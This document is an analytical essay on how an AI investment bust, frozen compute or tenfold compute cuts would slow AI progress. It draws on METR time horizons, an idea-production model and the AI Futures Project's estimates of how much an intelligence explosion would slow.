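A developer with a fixed stock of chips might get 100 units of compute from them a year and use 10 for final training, 40 for experiments and 50 for serving customers. If it raises final training to 40 units, its largest run can grow fourfold. The table shows three ways to find the extra 30 units.

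| Use | Before | Taken from experiments | Taken from customers | Taken equally from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Experiments | 40 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Customers | 50 | 50 | 20 | 35 |

The developer can do this only once. At the old pace of 5× a year, a fourfold increase replaces about ten months of growth, and a second one would need 160 units, more than the whole stock. Epoch AI's estimate of one to two years assumes that the total stock keeps growing, by about 2.2× a year in OpenAI's case. To keep up the fivefold pace, training's share would then have to grow only 2.3× a year, from 10% to 23% after one year and 52% after two. If the stock were frozen, the share would have to reach 50% within the first year.

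Google could go further, because much of its compute is outside its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, 2.5 times as many as DeepMind was using. The rest served cloud customers and Google's own products, such as recommendation systems, so Google would lose income by moving that compute to DeepMind.

SpaceX is now trying something similar. On 5 December Musk advertised for outside chips to run its Grok models for customers, so that SpaceX could train on all of the Colossus 2 data center that wasn't already rented out, as 自由時報's *馬斯克公開急租輝達GB300算力！揭大型GPU叢集租金逆勢上漲* (2026) reported. SpaceX can afford the replacement chips, but a developer in a bust might have to divert chips from serving its customers instead.

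### What the move would cost

Taking chips from experiments protects revenue but slows the search for better methods. If the cut from 40 units to 10 reduced the growth of A from 3× a year to 2×, the developer would have a training run four times as large, but its methods would fall a further factor of 1.5 behind each year compared with no cut. After about three and a half years, its effective compute would be lower than if it had left the chips where they were. Nobody knows how much A would slow, but a developer that expected a long bust would have good reason to protect its experiments.

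Diverting chips from serving customers reduces revenue right away. If OpenAI, with revenue of about $50 billion a year, cut the compute it uses to serve customers from 50 units to 20 and lost revenue in proportion, it would lose $30 billion a year. It would lose less if it turned away mainly people who don't pay, or if it made inference more efficient with methods like those in DeepSeek's designs.

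The pressure to keep serving customers is already growing. Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices fell 49% from late August while B200 rents rose 48%. At half the price, a developer has to sell twice as many tokens to earn the same revenue. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. But Phillips reports that spending on AI has slowed sharply even as use has surged, especially among the companies that use it most.

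The cost of moving chips to training therefore depends on what caused the bust. If investors withdrew while customers still wanted more than developers could supply, developers would lose sales with every chip they moved. If customers bought less, some chips would sit idle, and developers could train on them for little more than the cost of electricity. But developers would also have less revenue to pay for that electricity, their staff and their leases.

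A larger training run would also have to justify its cost. MacCarthy and Klaus, who expect developers to move compute toward inference, note that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, had levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. If most customers are content with cheaper models, a developer short of cash will find it hard to divert chips from serving them to training a better model, though it may have to if a rival's better model would win them over.

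### Scattered chips and long contracts

The chips that become available may be too spread out for a single large run. To finish its larger run within nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, the developer in the example would need 53% of its chips throughout. For OpenAI, with around 7 million H100-equivalents, that is 3.7 million. The Indiana site had 700,000 in mid-2026, and SpaceX planned about 1.4 million for Colossus 2, so a run of that size would have to use several sites.

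SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of communication delays and mismatched chips, and it rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Scattered chips are more useful for small experiments and for reinforcement learning, where a model can generate each of its attempts separately. A developer could move that work to isolated clusters and keep its best-connected ones for pretraining.

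Contracts would also slow the movement of chips between companies. For most of 2026, buyers signed contracts of up to five years for nearly all new capacity, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI mostly rents this way. Long contracts protect a solvent developer's supply but oblige it to keep paying the old price after rents have fallen. SpaceX's leases are more flexible because either side can end them with 90 days' notice. That let Anthropic hand back chips it no longer wanted, but SpaceX could also take back chips that Anthropic still needed.

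SpaceX also shows how renting out compute can compete with using it for research. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company now earns more than half of its revenue from these rentals, while Musk has sidelined some of its own AI projects. If rents collapsed, an owner like SpaceX would give up less income by training its own models.

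A laboratory that had lost its investors might not be able to afford even very cheap chips. Renting the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic gave up would cost about $2.2 billion a year at $5 an hour per chip. At $1 an hour, they would still cost about $440 million a year, and the owner might want part of that in advance from a tenant in financial trouble. Small AI companies that still have money would gain the most from lower rents, because the largest buyers shut them out of the market for much of 2026. But companies like Google and Meta, which own their chips and can pay for electricity with revenue from their other businesses, would be best placed to train very large models.

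## If compute grew more slowly or stopped growing

During a bust, developers could keep training and testing models on the chips already installed, but their compute would grow slowly or not at all. How much progress would remain depends on whether better methods also need growing compute. The simplest calculation assumes they don't.

### If efficiency kept its old pace

Suppose that training compute C has grown 4× a year and the compute-efficiency gain A has grown 3× a year, so that effective compute has grown 12× a year. Capability scores tend to rise by a similar amount with each doubling of effective compute, so a logarithmic scale is the fairest way to compare growth rates. If C stopped growing and A kept its pace, the share of the former growth that remained would be

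ln 3 / ln 12 ≈ 0.44

or 44%. Progress that used to take a year would take about two years and three months.

However, on Forethought's figures A would have grown only 1.9× a year after 2017, instead of 3.5×, if training runs had stayed the same size. With A growing 3.5× and C 4× a year, effective compute grew 14× a year, and a freeze would leave

ln 1.9 / ln 14 ≈ 0.24

or 24%. A year's progress would take about four years.

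Both calculations assume that researchers would make the same discoveries on the same dates even without more compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) drops that assumption. In its theory, A grows only because developers run experiments, so slower growth in compute also slows the search for better methods.

### METR's time horizon

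Whitfill and his co-authors measure AI progress by METR's time horizon, which rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each AI agent the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time increases. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. Its 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

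A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and an agent's chances on individual tasks vary. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who already knows the code.

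*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3× a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's R&D compute (experiments and training together) grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025.

### How slower compute growth shortens horizons

The theory has two parts. One is that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

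Y = F(C × A)

The other is a law of idea production, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain economic growth. If X is experiment compute, then

growth rate of A = constant × X^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much running more experiments speeds up research. If λ is 1, doubling the experiment compute makes A grow twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As A rises, each further 1% improvement takes more experiments.

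Suppose X grows at a steady rate. If A grows too slowly to keep up, X^λ outpaces A^β and research speeds up. If A grows too fast, ideas get harder to find faster than experiments multiply, and research slows down. A therefore settles at a growth rate where the two balance:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of X

One estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95. At that value, A grows 3.7× a year in the long run if experiment compute grows 4× a year, and 1.9× if experiment compute grows 2×.

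Now let γ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon's growth rate is γ times the combined growth rates of C and A. If developers keep dividing their R&D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and X both grow as fast as the total, which gives

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

Y and R&D compute have both grown at steady rates, which is possible in this theory only if γ has stayed constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. For example, if compute grew 2× a year instead of 4×, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. But if A kept growing 3× a year despite the same slowdown, log effective compute would still grow at 72% of its former rate.

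Steady past growth can't show which of these is right. If A had grown 3.5× a year for reasons unrelated to compute, compute and horizons would still have grown steadily. The 50% result therefore depends on the law of idea production that Whitfill and colleagues assume.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Each developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods, so within a family A is roughly fixed and only C changes. If γ is constant, a plot of log horizon against log compute should be a straight line, with the same slope for both families.

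A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within the families, across about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size varied. After Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this with the Chinchilla formula, a single slope explained 95% of the variation. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

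The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. If γ is 0.45, growth in training compute explains only part of the observed growth in horizons, and A must have grown about 3.5× a year to explain the rest (95% confidence interval: 1.9× to 37×).

This is reasonable support for the link between effective compute and horizons, but the test covers only two families and 30 data points. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from scores on other tests, and they measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does.

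The same growth in compute may increase the length of tasks AI can complete by less today than it has on average since 2019. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The average growth in task length since 2019 includes that easier period.

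### A forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

To estimate the effect of a realistic slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate and that growth after 2030 would continue at its 2029–2030 pace. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

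AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80% reliability on those tasks would take seven years longer, while reaching 50% reliability on week-long tasks would take only two years longer.

The delays are longer for harder milestones because these need more doublings after the slowdown begins. Suppose that when it begins, the 50% horizon is two doublings short of a month and the 80% horizon is five short. At seven months per doubling, they would get there in 14 and 35 months. At 14 months per doubling, they would take 28 and 70 months, a delay of 14 months for the 50% horizon and almost three years for the 80% horizon.

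Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which γ falls as compute grows, because their data had flattened a little. This version fits slightly better and lengthens the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. A bend barely visible in the data can therefore matter more than the choice of spending plan.

### Horizons in late 2026

Horizons have since grown much faster than the forecast assumed. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the seven-month trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by March. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an account in The Information, reported that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

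A working month is only about two doublings longer than a working week. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would complete month-long tasks around mid-2027. Even if each takes 14 months, half the old pace, it would do so in 2029. The 2033 date now looks far too late unless compute growth nearly stops.

The exact horizons are uncertain, however. Cotra gives the 12-hour estimate a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. It has since added longer tasks, but the full title of its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) also warns that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

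The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent pace and 17 months if horizons doubled every 14 months. A slowdown would therefore delay milestones and make their dates harder to predict.

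Horizons on actual work are also much shorter than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure, a gap of about five doublings, and 41 times as long as Google's. If progress on real work also depends on compute, it has further to go than benchmark progress and would be delayed longer.

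The recent acceleration doesn't by itself refute the theory, because it may have come from compute too. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's figures, estimates recent growth at about 10× a year, up from 3× before 2024, and predicts that it will slow once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of compute. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than total compute. If AI agents caused the acceleration instead, the theory leaves out something important.

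### OpenAI's plans in late 2026

OpenAI has also raised its spending plans. In February 2026 it told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. By July its projection had reportedly risen to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). A presentation from the same month put compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, though this may include items that the February figure left out (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

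In the theory, progress depends on how fast compute grows, and a larger spending total doesn't necessarily restore the old growth rate. Even the most generous plan, $856 billion in total, implies some slowdown. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and raises its spending by the same percentage each year, spending has to grow about 1.65× a year to reach that total. With chip performance per dollar improving 1.49× a year, OpenAI's compute would grow about 2.5× a year, compared with 3.3× in the past. By the theory's main equation, horizons would then grow about three quarters as fast as on the old trend, doubling every nine months or so.

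Construction times could slow growth further. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 if its past growth continued, but that lengthening lead times would delay it until around 2035.

OpenAI also needs outside funding to carry out its plan. The July presentation projects that it will spend $278 billion more than it takes in by the end of 2030, even if its annual revenue reaches $350 billion that year. In October it cut the target for a funding round from $30 billion to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). That is small beside $856 billion, and partners finance much of the construction, but those partners depend on nervous lenders too.

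### If a bust also cuts hiring

The main theory leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues add them in an appendix by replacing experiment compute X in the law of idea production with

X^(1−α) × L^α

where L is the number of researchers and α is their share in producing ideas. This allows more substitution between researchers and compute than fixed proportions would, but less than the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. For OpenAI, α is about 0.67, and the company's staff has grown 1.6× a year.

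If compute growth halved while staff kept growing at that rate, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because researchers affect only A, while compute affects both A and C, and because staff has grown much more slowly than compute.

With the same figures, if compute stopped growing, horizons would still grow about 15% a year, doubling about every five years, as long as the company kept hiring at its old pace. But investors' money pays for researchers as well as chips, so a bust would probably cut both. If compute growth and staff growth both halved, with staff growth falling from 1.6× to about 1.26× a year, horizon growth would halve too. If hiring and compute growth both stopped, long-run progress would stop too.

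### If AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues state openly that their theory rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself faster and faster without more chips. The appendix's formula can show what would happen if AI agents replaced human researchers. L would then grow in proportion to A, since the same chips could run more agents. Better methods then speed up research at the same time as further ideas become harder to find. Progress sustains itself only if

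α × λ/β > 1

With Whitfill's figures, the left side is 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64. Progress would still fade after a freeze, but it would take nearly three times as long.

This helps explain why progress sustained itself in about half of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency rises 2.1-fold with each doubling of research effort, which corresponds to a λ/β of about 1.07. If research needs no experiment compute, α is 1 and α times λ/β is also about 1.07, just above the threshold. If α is 0.67, the product falls to 0.72, which is below it.

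Neither calculation accounts for agents getting better at research as well as more numerous. Agents may already be improving in this way at Anthropic, although METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused the recent acceleration in the company's benchmark progress, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). If agents learned to choose experiments much better than people do, the exponents estimated from years of human research would no longer apply.

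### When compute stops growing

The main equation describes the long-run rate of horizon growth, which is zero if compute stops growing. Whitfill and colleagues assume for simplicity that growth reaches its long-run rate at once. They justify this by arguing that compute is growing so fast that research adjusts to a new pace within months, though they acknowledge that developers need time to turn new compute into better methods and finished models. If compute stops growing, the adjustment is much slower.

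Researchers with a fixed stock of chips can still run as many experiments as they did the year before. Suppose β is 1. A year of those experiments then adds the same absolute amount to A every year, but A keeps getting larger, so each addition is a smaller percentage gain. If A starts at 1 and was growing at a rate g just before the freeze, then after t years

A = 1 + g × t

For growth of 3.5× a year, g is ln 3.5, or about 1.25, so A reaches 2.25 after one year, 3.5 after two and 4.75 after three. The table compares each year's gain with the earlier 14× annual growth in effective compute. Its last column assumes that gains from scale-dependent innovations also stop immediately, so A starts from growth of 1.9× a year.

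| Year of the freeze | Gain in A during the year | Share of former growth | Share if scale-dependent gains stop too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25× | 31% | 19% |
| 2 | 1.56× | 17% | 13% |
| 3 | 1.36× | 12% | 9% |
| 5 | 1.21× | 7% | 6% |
| 10 | 1.10× | 4% | 3% |

The simple calculations at the start of this section gave 44% and 24% for every year of a freeze. If experiments matter as much as the theory assumes, those figures are too high even for the first year and much too high after that.

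With β at 1 and γ at 0.45, the time horizon would double in about three years and take about 18 years to grow from a working week to a working month. These times depend heavily on β. If β is 0.5, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly, and the step from a week to a month takes about six years. If methods were improving twice as fast when the freeze began, perhaps because of AI agents, both times would halve. Nobody has been able to measure how fast progress fades at fixed compute, because the frontier developers' compute has never stopped growing for long.

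Developers might also get one more increase in effective compute by moving compute from experiments to training. Suppose a developer has 100 units of R&D compute and raises the amount used for training from 10 to 20. Training compute doubles, while experiment compute falls by only a ninth, from 90 units to 80. With λ/β at 0.95, effective compute ends up about 1.8 times as high as it would have been, even after the loss of experiments has had its full effect on A. That would make the horizon about 30% longer but would not restore lasting growth.

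A flat budget would slow progress far less than a frozen stock of chips. If developers kept spending the same amount each year, cheaper chips would still increase their compute by about 50% a year. By the theory's main equation, horizons would then grow at about a third of their old rate, doubling every 21 months. However, a bust might also slow the improvement in chips.

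## If compute were cut tenfold

Suppose a bust left a developer with a tenth of its former compute. Before it could train a new model from scratch that matched its last one, its methods would have to become ten times as efficient. If the compute-efficiency gain A grows by a factor a every year, the wait in years is

t = ln 10 / ln a

If algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year, the fastest of the broader estimates, it would make up for a tenfold cut in compute in one year. At 3× a year, this would take 2.1 years. At 1.9×, roughly the rate that past inventions would have given if training runs had stayed the same size, it would take 3.6 years.

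After those 2.1 years, the developer has only regained its original level of effective compute. If the past trend of 15× growth a year had continued, its effective compute would have grown about 290-fold over the same period. The 2.1 years does not include the time needed to make up that lost growth.

The wait would also be slightly longer than the formula implies, because some methods save less compute in smaller runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts improves efficiency 1.1× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4× at 10²⁵. If the gain shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold drop in compute, that factor is about 1.3. A tenfold cut would then lower effective compute 13-fold, which adds about three months to the wait if algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year.

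A far bigger problem is that the formula leaves out the harm the cut would do to research. A developer with a tenth of the compute could run only about a tenth as many experiments, so A would grow more slowly too.

### An estimate that includes the damage to research

*Plan A*, a list of research questions from AI Futures Project dated July 2026, gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in R&D compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI takes over AI research and keeps speeding up its own improvement.

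The group, a nonprofit that also wrote the AI 2027 scenario, had published a proposal a day earlier to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the proposal, also called Plan A, on 9 July. Such a plan would slow AI mainly by limiting compute, so the group needed to know how well those limits would work.

The estimate comes from a modified version of the group's AI Futures Model, which simulates a leading developer. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the model's pace of research depends on experiment compute, coding by people and AI, and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Only some of the model's parameters come from data, and its builders call the rest intuitive guesses.

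The sixfold slowdown is relative to a freeze in compute, not to continued growth. The group measured how long the simulated developer took to get from one milestone to another with compute frozen, and how long it took if compute fell tenfold at the first milestone and stayed at that level. The slowdown is therefore in addition to any delay the freeze itself causes.

The delay depends heavily on timing. In an earlier run of the model, AI took over all of a developer's coding in 2030 if compute kept growing. If growth stopped at the start of 2027, this happened in 2039, so the wait was about four times as long. If growth stopped at the start of 2029, it happened in March 2031, a delay of only about a year. The same is true of a cut, since a sixfold slowdown adds ten years to a process with two years left, but only ten months to one with two months left.

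The dates in that run are already out of date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, AIs will become so good at AI research in 2027 that a company would rather lose its human researchers than the AIs. If they are right, a bust in 2027 could hit developers in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

### Adding up training as it happens

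The usual formula, E = C × A, exaggerates the slowdown when compute falls suddenly. If C is the compute a developer uses for training in a year, a tenfold cut immediately lowers the developer's capability in the formula, even though the developer still has its best model and can keep training it.

Defining C instead as all the training compute the developer has ever used understates the slowdown. The cut hardly changes that total, and every new method multiplies all of it, including compute used in training runs that ended years ago, which a new algorithm can't improve.

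The model behind the sixfold estimate avoids both errors by counting each unit of compute at the efficiency of the methods in use when the developer spends it. In that version,

increase in E per year = C × A

where C is training compute per year. Suppose that E is 100, A is 1 and the developer uses 100 units a year for training. E then rises by 100 in a year. After a tenfold cut it rises by only 10. If A doubles, it rises by 20 a year, but the original 100 stays at 100, because the developer did that training with the old methods.

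The model treats AI development as one endless training run, but developers sometimes start again from scratch, for example because a new design can't use the old model's parameters. With a tenth of the compute, rebuilding would take much longer, so a real tenfold cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than the model predicts.

### Deriving the slowdown

The growth rate of effective compute is C × A / E. If a cut divides C by k, this rate also falls by a factor of k at once. E then grows slowly while A continues to improve, so the rate recovers until E is growing as fast as A:

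C × A / E = growth rate of A

For the growth of A, the model uses nearly the same law of idea production as Whitfill and colleagues, with research effort R in place of experiment compute:

growth rate of A = R / A^β

As before, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Let ε be the elasticity of research effort, R, to experiment compute, so a 1% fall in experiment compute lowers R by ε%. Cutting experiment compute by a factor of k then divides R by k^ε.

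Now take two developers at the moment each reaches the same level of E. One has had its compute frozen, and the other has had it cut by a factor of k. Let N be how many times faster the frozen developer is progressing. The other developer has 1/k of the training compute and grows at 1/N of the speed, so by the balance above its A must be k/N times as high. It took longer to get there and found more methods along the way. But this also means that its remaining ideas are harder to find, by a factor of (k/N)^β. Its research is therefore slower for two reasons:

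N = k^ε × (k/N)^β

Solving for N gives

N = k^((ε + β)/(1 + β))

If β is close to zero, ideas never get harder to find, and N is k^ε, which reflects only the loss of research effort. If β is very large, research hardly improves methods, so progress depends on training compute and N is k. If research effort falls in proportion to experiment compute, ε is 1 and N is k for any β.

For example, with ε = 0.6 and β = 0.8, a tenfold cut gives

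N = 10^(1.4/1.8) ≈ 6

which matches the group's median. These values are an illustration, not the group's own estimates, but both are plausible. With the AI Futures Model's default settings, ε can't exceed 0.65, and it approaches that limit when a shortage of compute holds research back.

The value of β has some independent support. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that efficiency doubles about 1.2 times for each doubling of cumulative research effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. β is roughly one divided by that number, so it would be about 0.8, with a range of 0.3 to 2.5. Across that range, N varies only from about 5 to 8.

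The formula gives the pace after progress has settled. Progress is slower at first, running at a tenth of its former speed right after the cut. With the same values and no speed-up from AI researchers, the first tenfold increase in effective compute takes 6.7 times as long as under a freeze, and later ones take six times as long.

These values also show how optimistic the 2.1-year wait was. Suppose A was growing 3× a year before the cut. If the developer kept all its experiment compute but ideas got harder to find, a tenfold gain in efficiency would take about six years. If it also lost nine tenths of that compute, its research effort would fall to a quarter of its earlier level and the gain would take about 24 years. AI agents that doubled research effort throughout would shorten this to about 12 years. A developer in that position would do far better to keep training its existing model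 than to start from scratch.

### How reliable the sixfold figure is

According to the AI Futures Project, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast A is growing now. The group assumes perhaps 10× a year. If A has grown faster than that while research effort grew as the group assumes, ideas are not getting harder to find as quickly as it thinks, so β is lower and the slowdown is smaller.

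The recent acceleration at Anthropic, the basis for Lifland and colleagues' new forecast, doesn't settle this. METR attributes the acceleration mainly to help from AI, which increases research effort but doesn't necessarily mean that ideas are easier to find.

The value of ε is also uncertain, because the group estimated it partly by asking AI researchers. Their answers suggest that ten times as much experiment compute would raise research effort about 2.5-fold today, which makes ε about 0.4. With β at 0.8, N would then be 4.6. Progress slowed by a similar amount, about fivefold, in the group's simulation of a cut two years before AI takes over all coding. For later cuts, with the other parameters at their median values, the simulated slowdown ranged from 5.2-fold to about 6-fold.

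The formula also assumes that ε is the same over the whole tenfold range, which is doubtful today. Researchers who lose a few percent of their experiment compute can drop their least promising tests, but losing nine tenths would force them to drop good ones, and some ideas may need larger tests than they could still run. If researchers can't replace experiments at all, as the lower of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, ε could be close to 1 and the slowdown close to tenfold.

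Scarcity could instead lower ε. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that developers with vast amounts of AI labour could shift to research that needs less experiment compute, a shift the model doesn't include. Developers short of chips would have a strong reason to do this. If the shift lowered ε to 0.3, a tenfold cut would slow progress about fourfold. The model also assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. During a bust, data could improve more slowly or more quickly than that, since a developer might have less money for experts who write training examples but more time to improve the data it already has.

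The model also leaves out investors, since it assumes that AI progress doesn't affect the growth of compute. ronbodkin (2026) makes the same assumption in a related model in *AI Takeoff*, with compute growing about 180% a year, and considers it reasonable over about two years "absent a market crash". In a bust, slower progress could disappoint customers and investors, who would then pay for less compute and slow progress further. A sixfold slowdown that began with a loss of money might therefore get worse.

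### If a developer protects some uses

The sixfold estimate assumes that a developer cuts training, experiments and AI researchers equally. If it cuts training compute by k₁ and experiment compute by k₂, the same derivation gives

N = (k₂^ε × k₁^β)^(1/(1 + β))

With ε at 0.6 and β at 0.8, a tenfold cut to training compute alone would slow progress by a factor of 2.8, and the same cut to experiment compute alone would slow it by a factor of 2.2. The two factors multiply to give the same sixfold slowdown as before.

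Training usually takes the smaller share of R&D compute, so protecting it takes fewer chips than protecting experiments. Suppose a developer with 100 units uses 10 for training and 90 for experiments. Cutting both tenfold leaves 1 and 9. If the developer instead splits the remaining 10 units into 4 for training and 6 for experiments, training falls only 2.5-fold, experiments fall 15-fold, and progress slows 3.7-fold. However, the developer could have made a similar shift before the cut, so the gain comes from changing the split and does not make the lost compute less valuable. An elasticity that held for small changes may also not hold when experiments fall 15-fold.

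A developer short of money is more likely to protect sales than research. Such a developer might divide 100 units of compute equally between customers and R&D, then lose half of its chips. If it cuts both equally, R&D falls from 50 units to 25 and progress slows 1.7-fold. If it keeps 40 units for customers, R&D falls fivefold to 10 units and progress slows 3.5-fold. If it keeps 40 units for R&D, progress slows only 1.2-fold, but just 10 units are left to earn revenue. Moving compute between uses can therefore make a moderate loss of chips severe for research, or almost cancel its effect on research.

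*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes such a shift as a deliberate way to slow AI. Its illustrative developer uses 64% of its compute for R&D that makes AI more capable and 19% for customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this R&D at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, even though the developer would keep all its chips. By the formula, this 4.3-fold cut would slow progress about threefold, which would add a year to a process that would otherwise take six months.

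### Cuts of two or three times

A tenfold cut is useful for planning an international agreement, but most kinds of bust would cause a smaller one. Installed chips would still be worth running, and a developer that kept half its income could probably keep at least half its compute. If chip rental prices fell by 30%, it could keep 71%, a 1.4-fold cut that would slow progress about 1.3-fold compared with a freeze in compute.

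The way investors fund growth also makes a tenfold cut less likely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to fund a large expansion in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see the returns before committing to the next. If they lose confidence, they can refuse to fund the next stage, but the chips from earlier stages are already in place. The tenfold case is therefore more relevant to a single company that rents its chips and runs out of cash than to the whole industry.

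The table shows the formula's results for smaller cuts, again with ε at 0.6 and β at 0.8. The last column converts the group's 80% interval for a tenfold cut to these smaller cuts, assuming the same exponent applies to cuts of every size.

| Cut in R&D compute | Time to regain the old level if A still grew 3× a year | Slowdown compared with a freeze | Range from the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
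| 2× | 8 months | 1.7× | 1.5–1.9× |
| 3× | 1 year | 2.4× | 1.8–2.7× |
| 10× | 2.1 years | 6× | 3.5–8× |

The estimated slowdown from a small cut also depends less on the disputed parameters. Halving compute would slow progress by only 2× even in the extreme case where ε is 1. But any cut would slow progress more than a freeze alone. If METR's time horizon would double in about three years with compute frozen, it would take five to six years to double after compute was halved.

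Progress would speed up again if compute returned. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies the AI Futures Project's estimate in reverse. It assumes that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so a hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times faster. A developer that got its chips back after a bust would progress even faster at first, because it could immediately apply the methods it had found during the shortage to much larger training runs.
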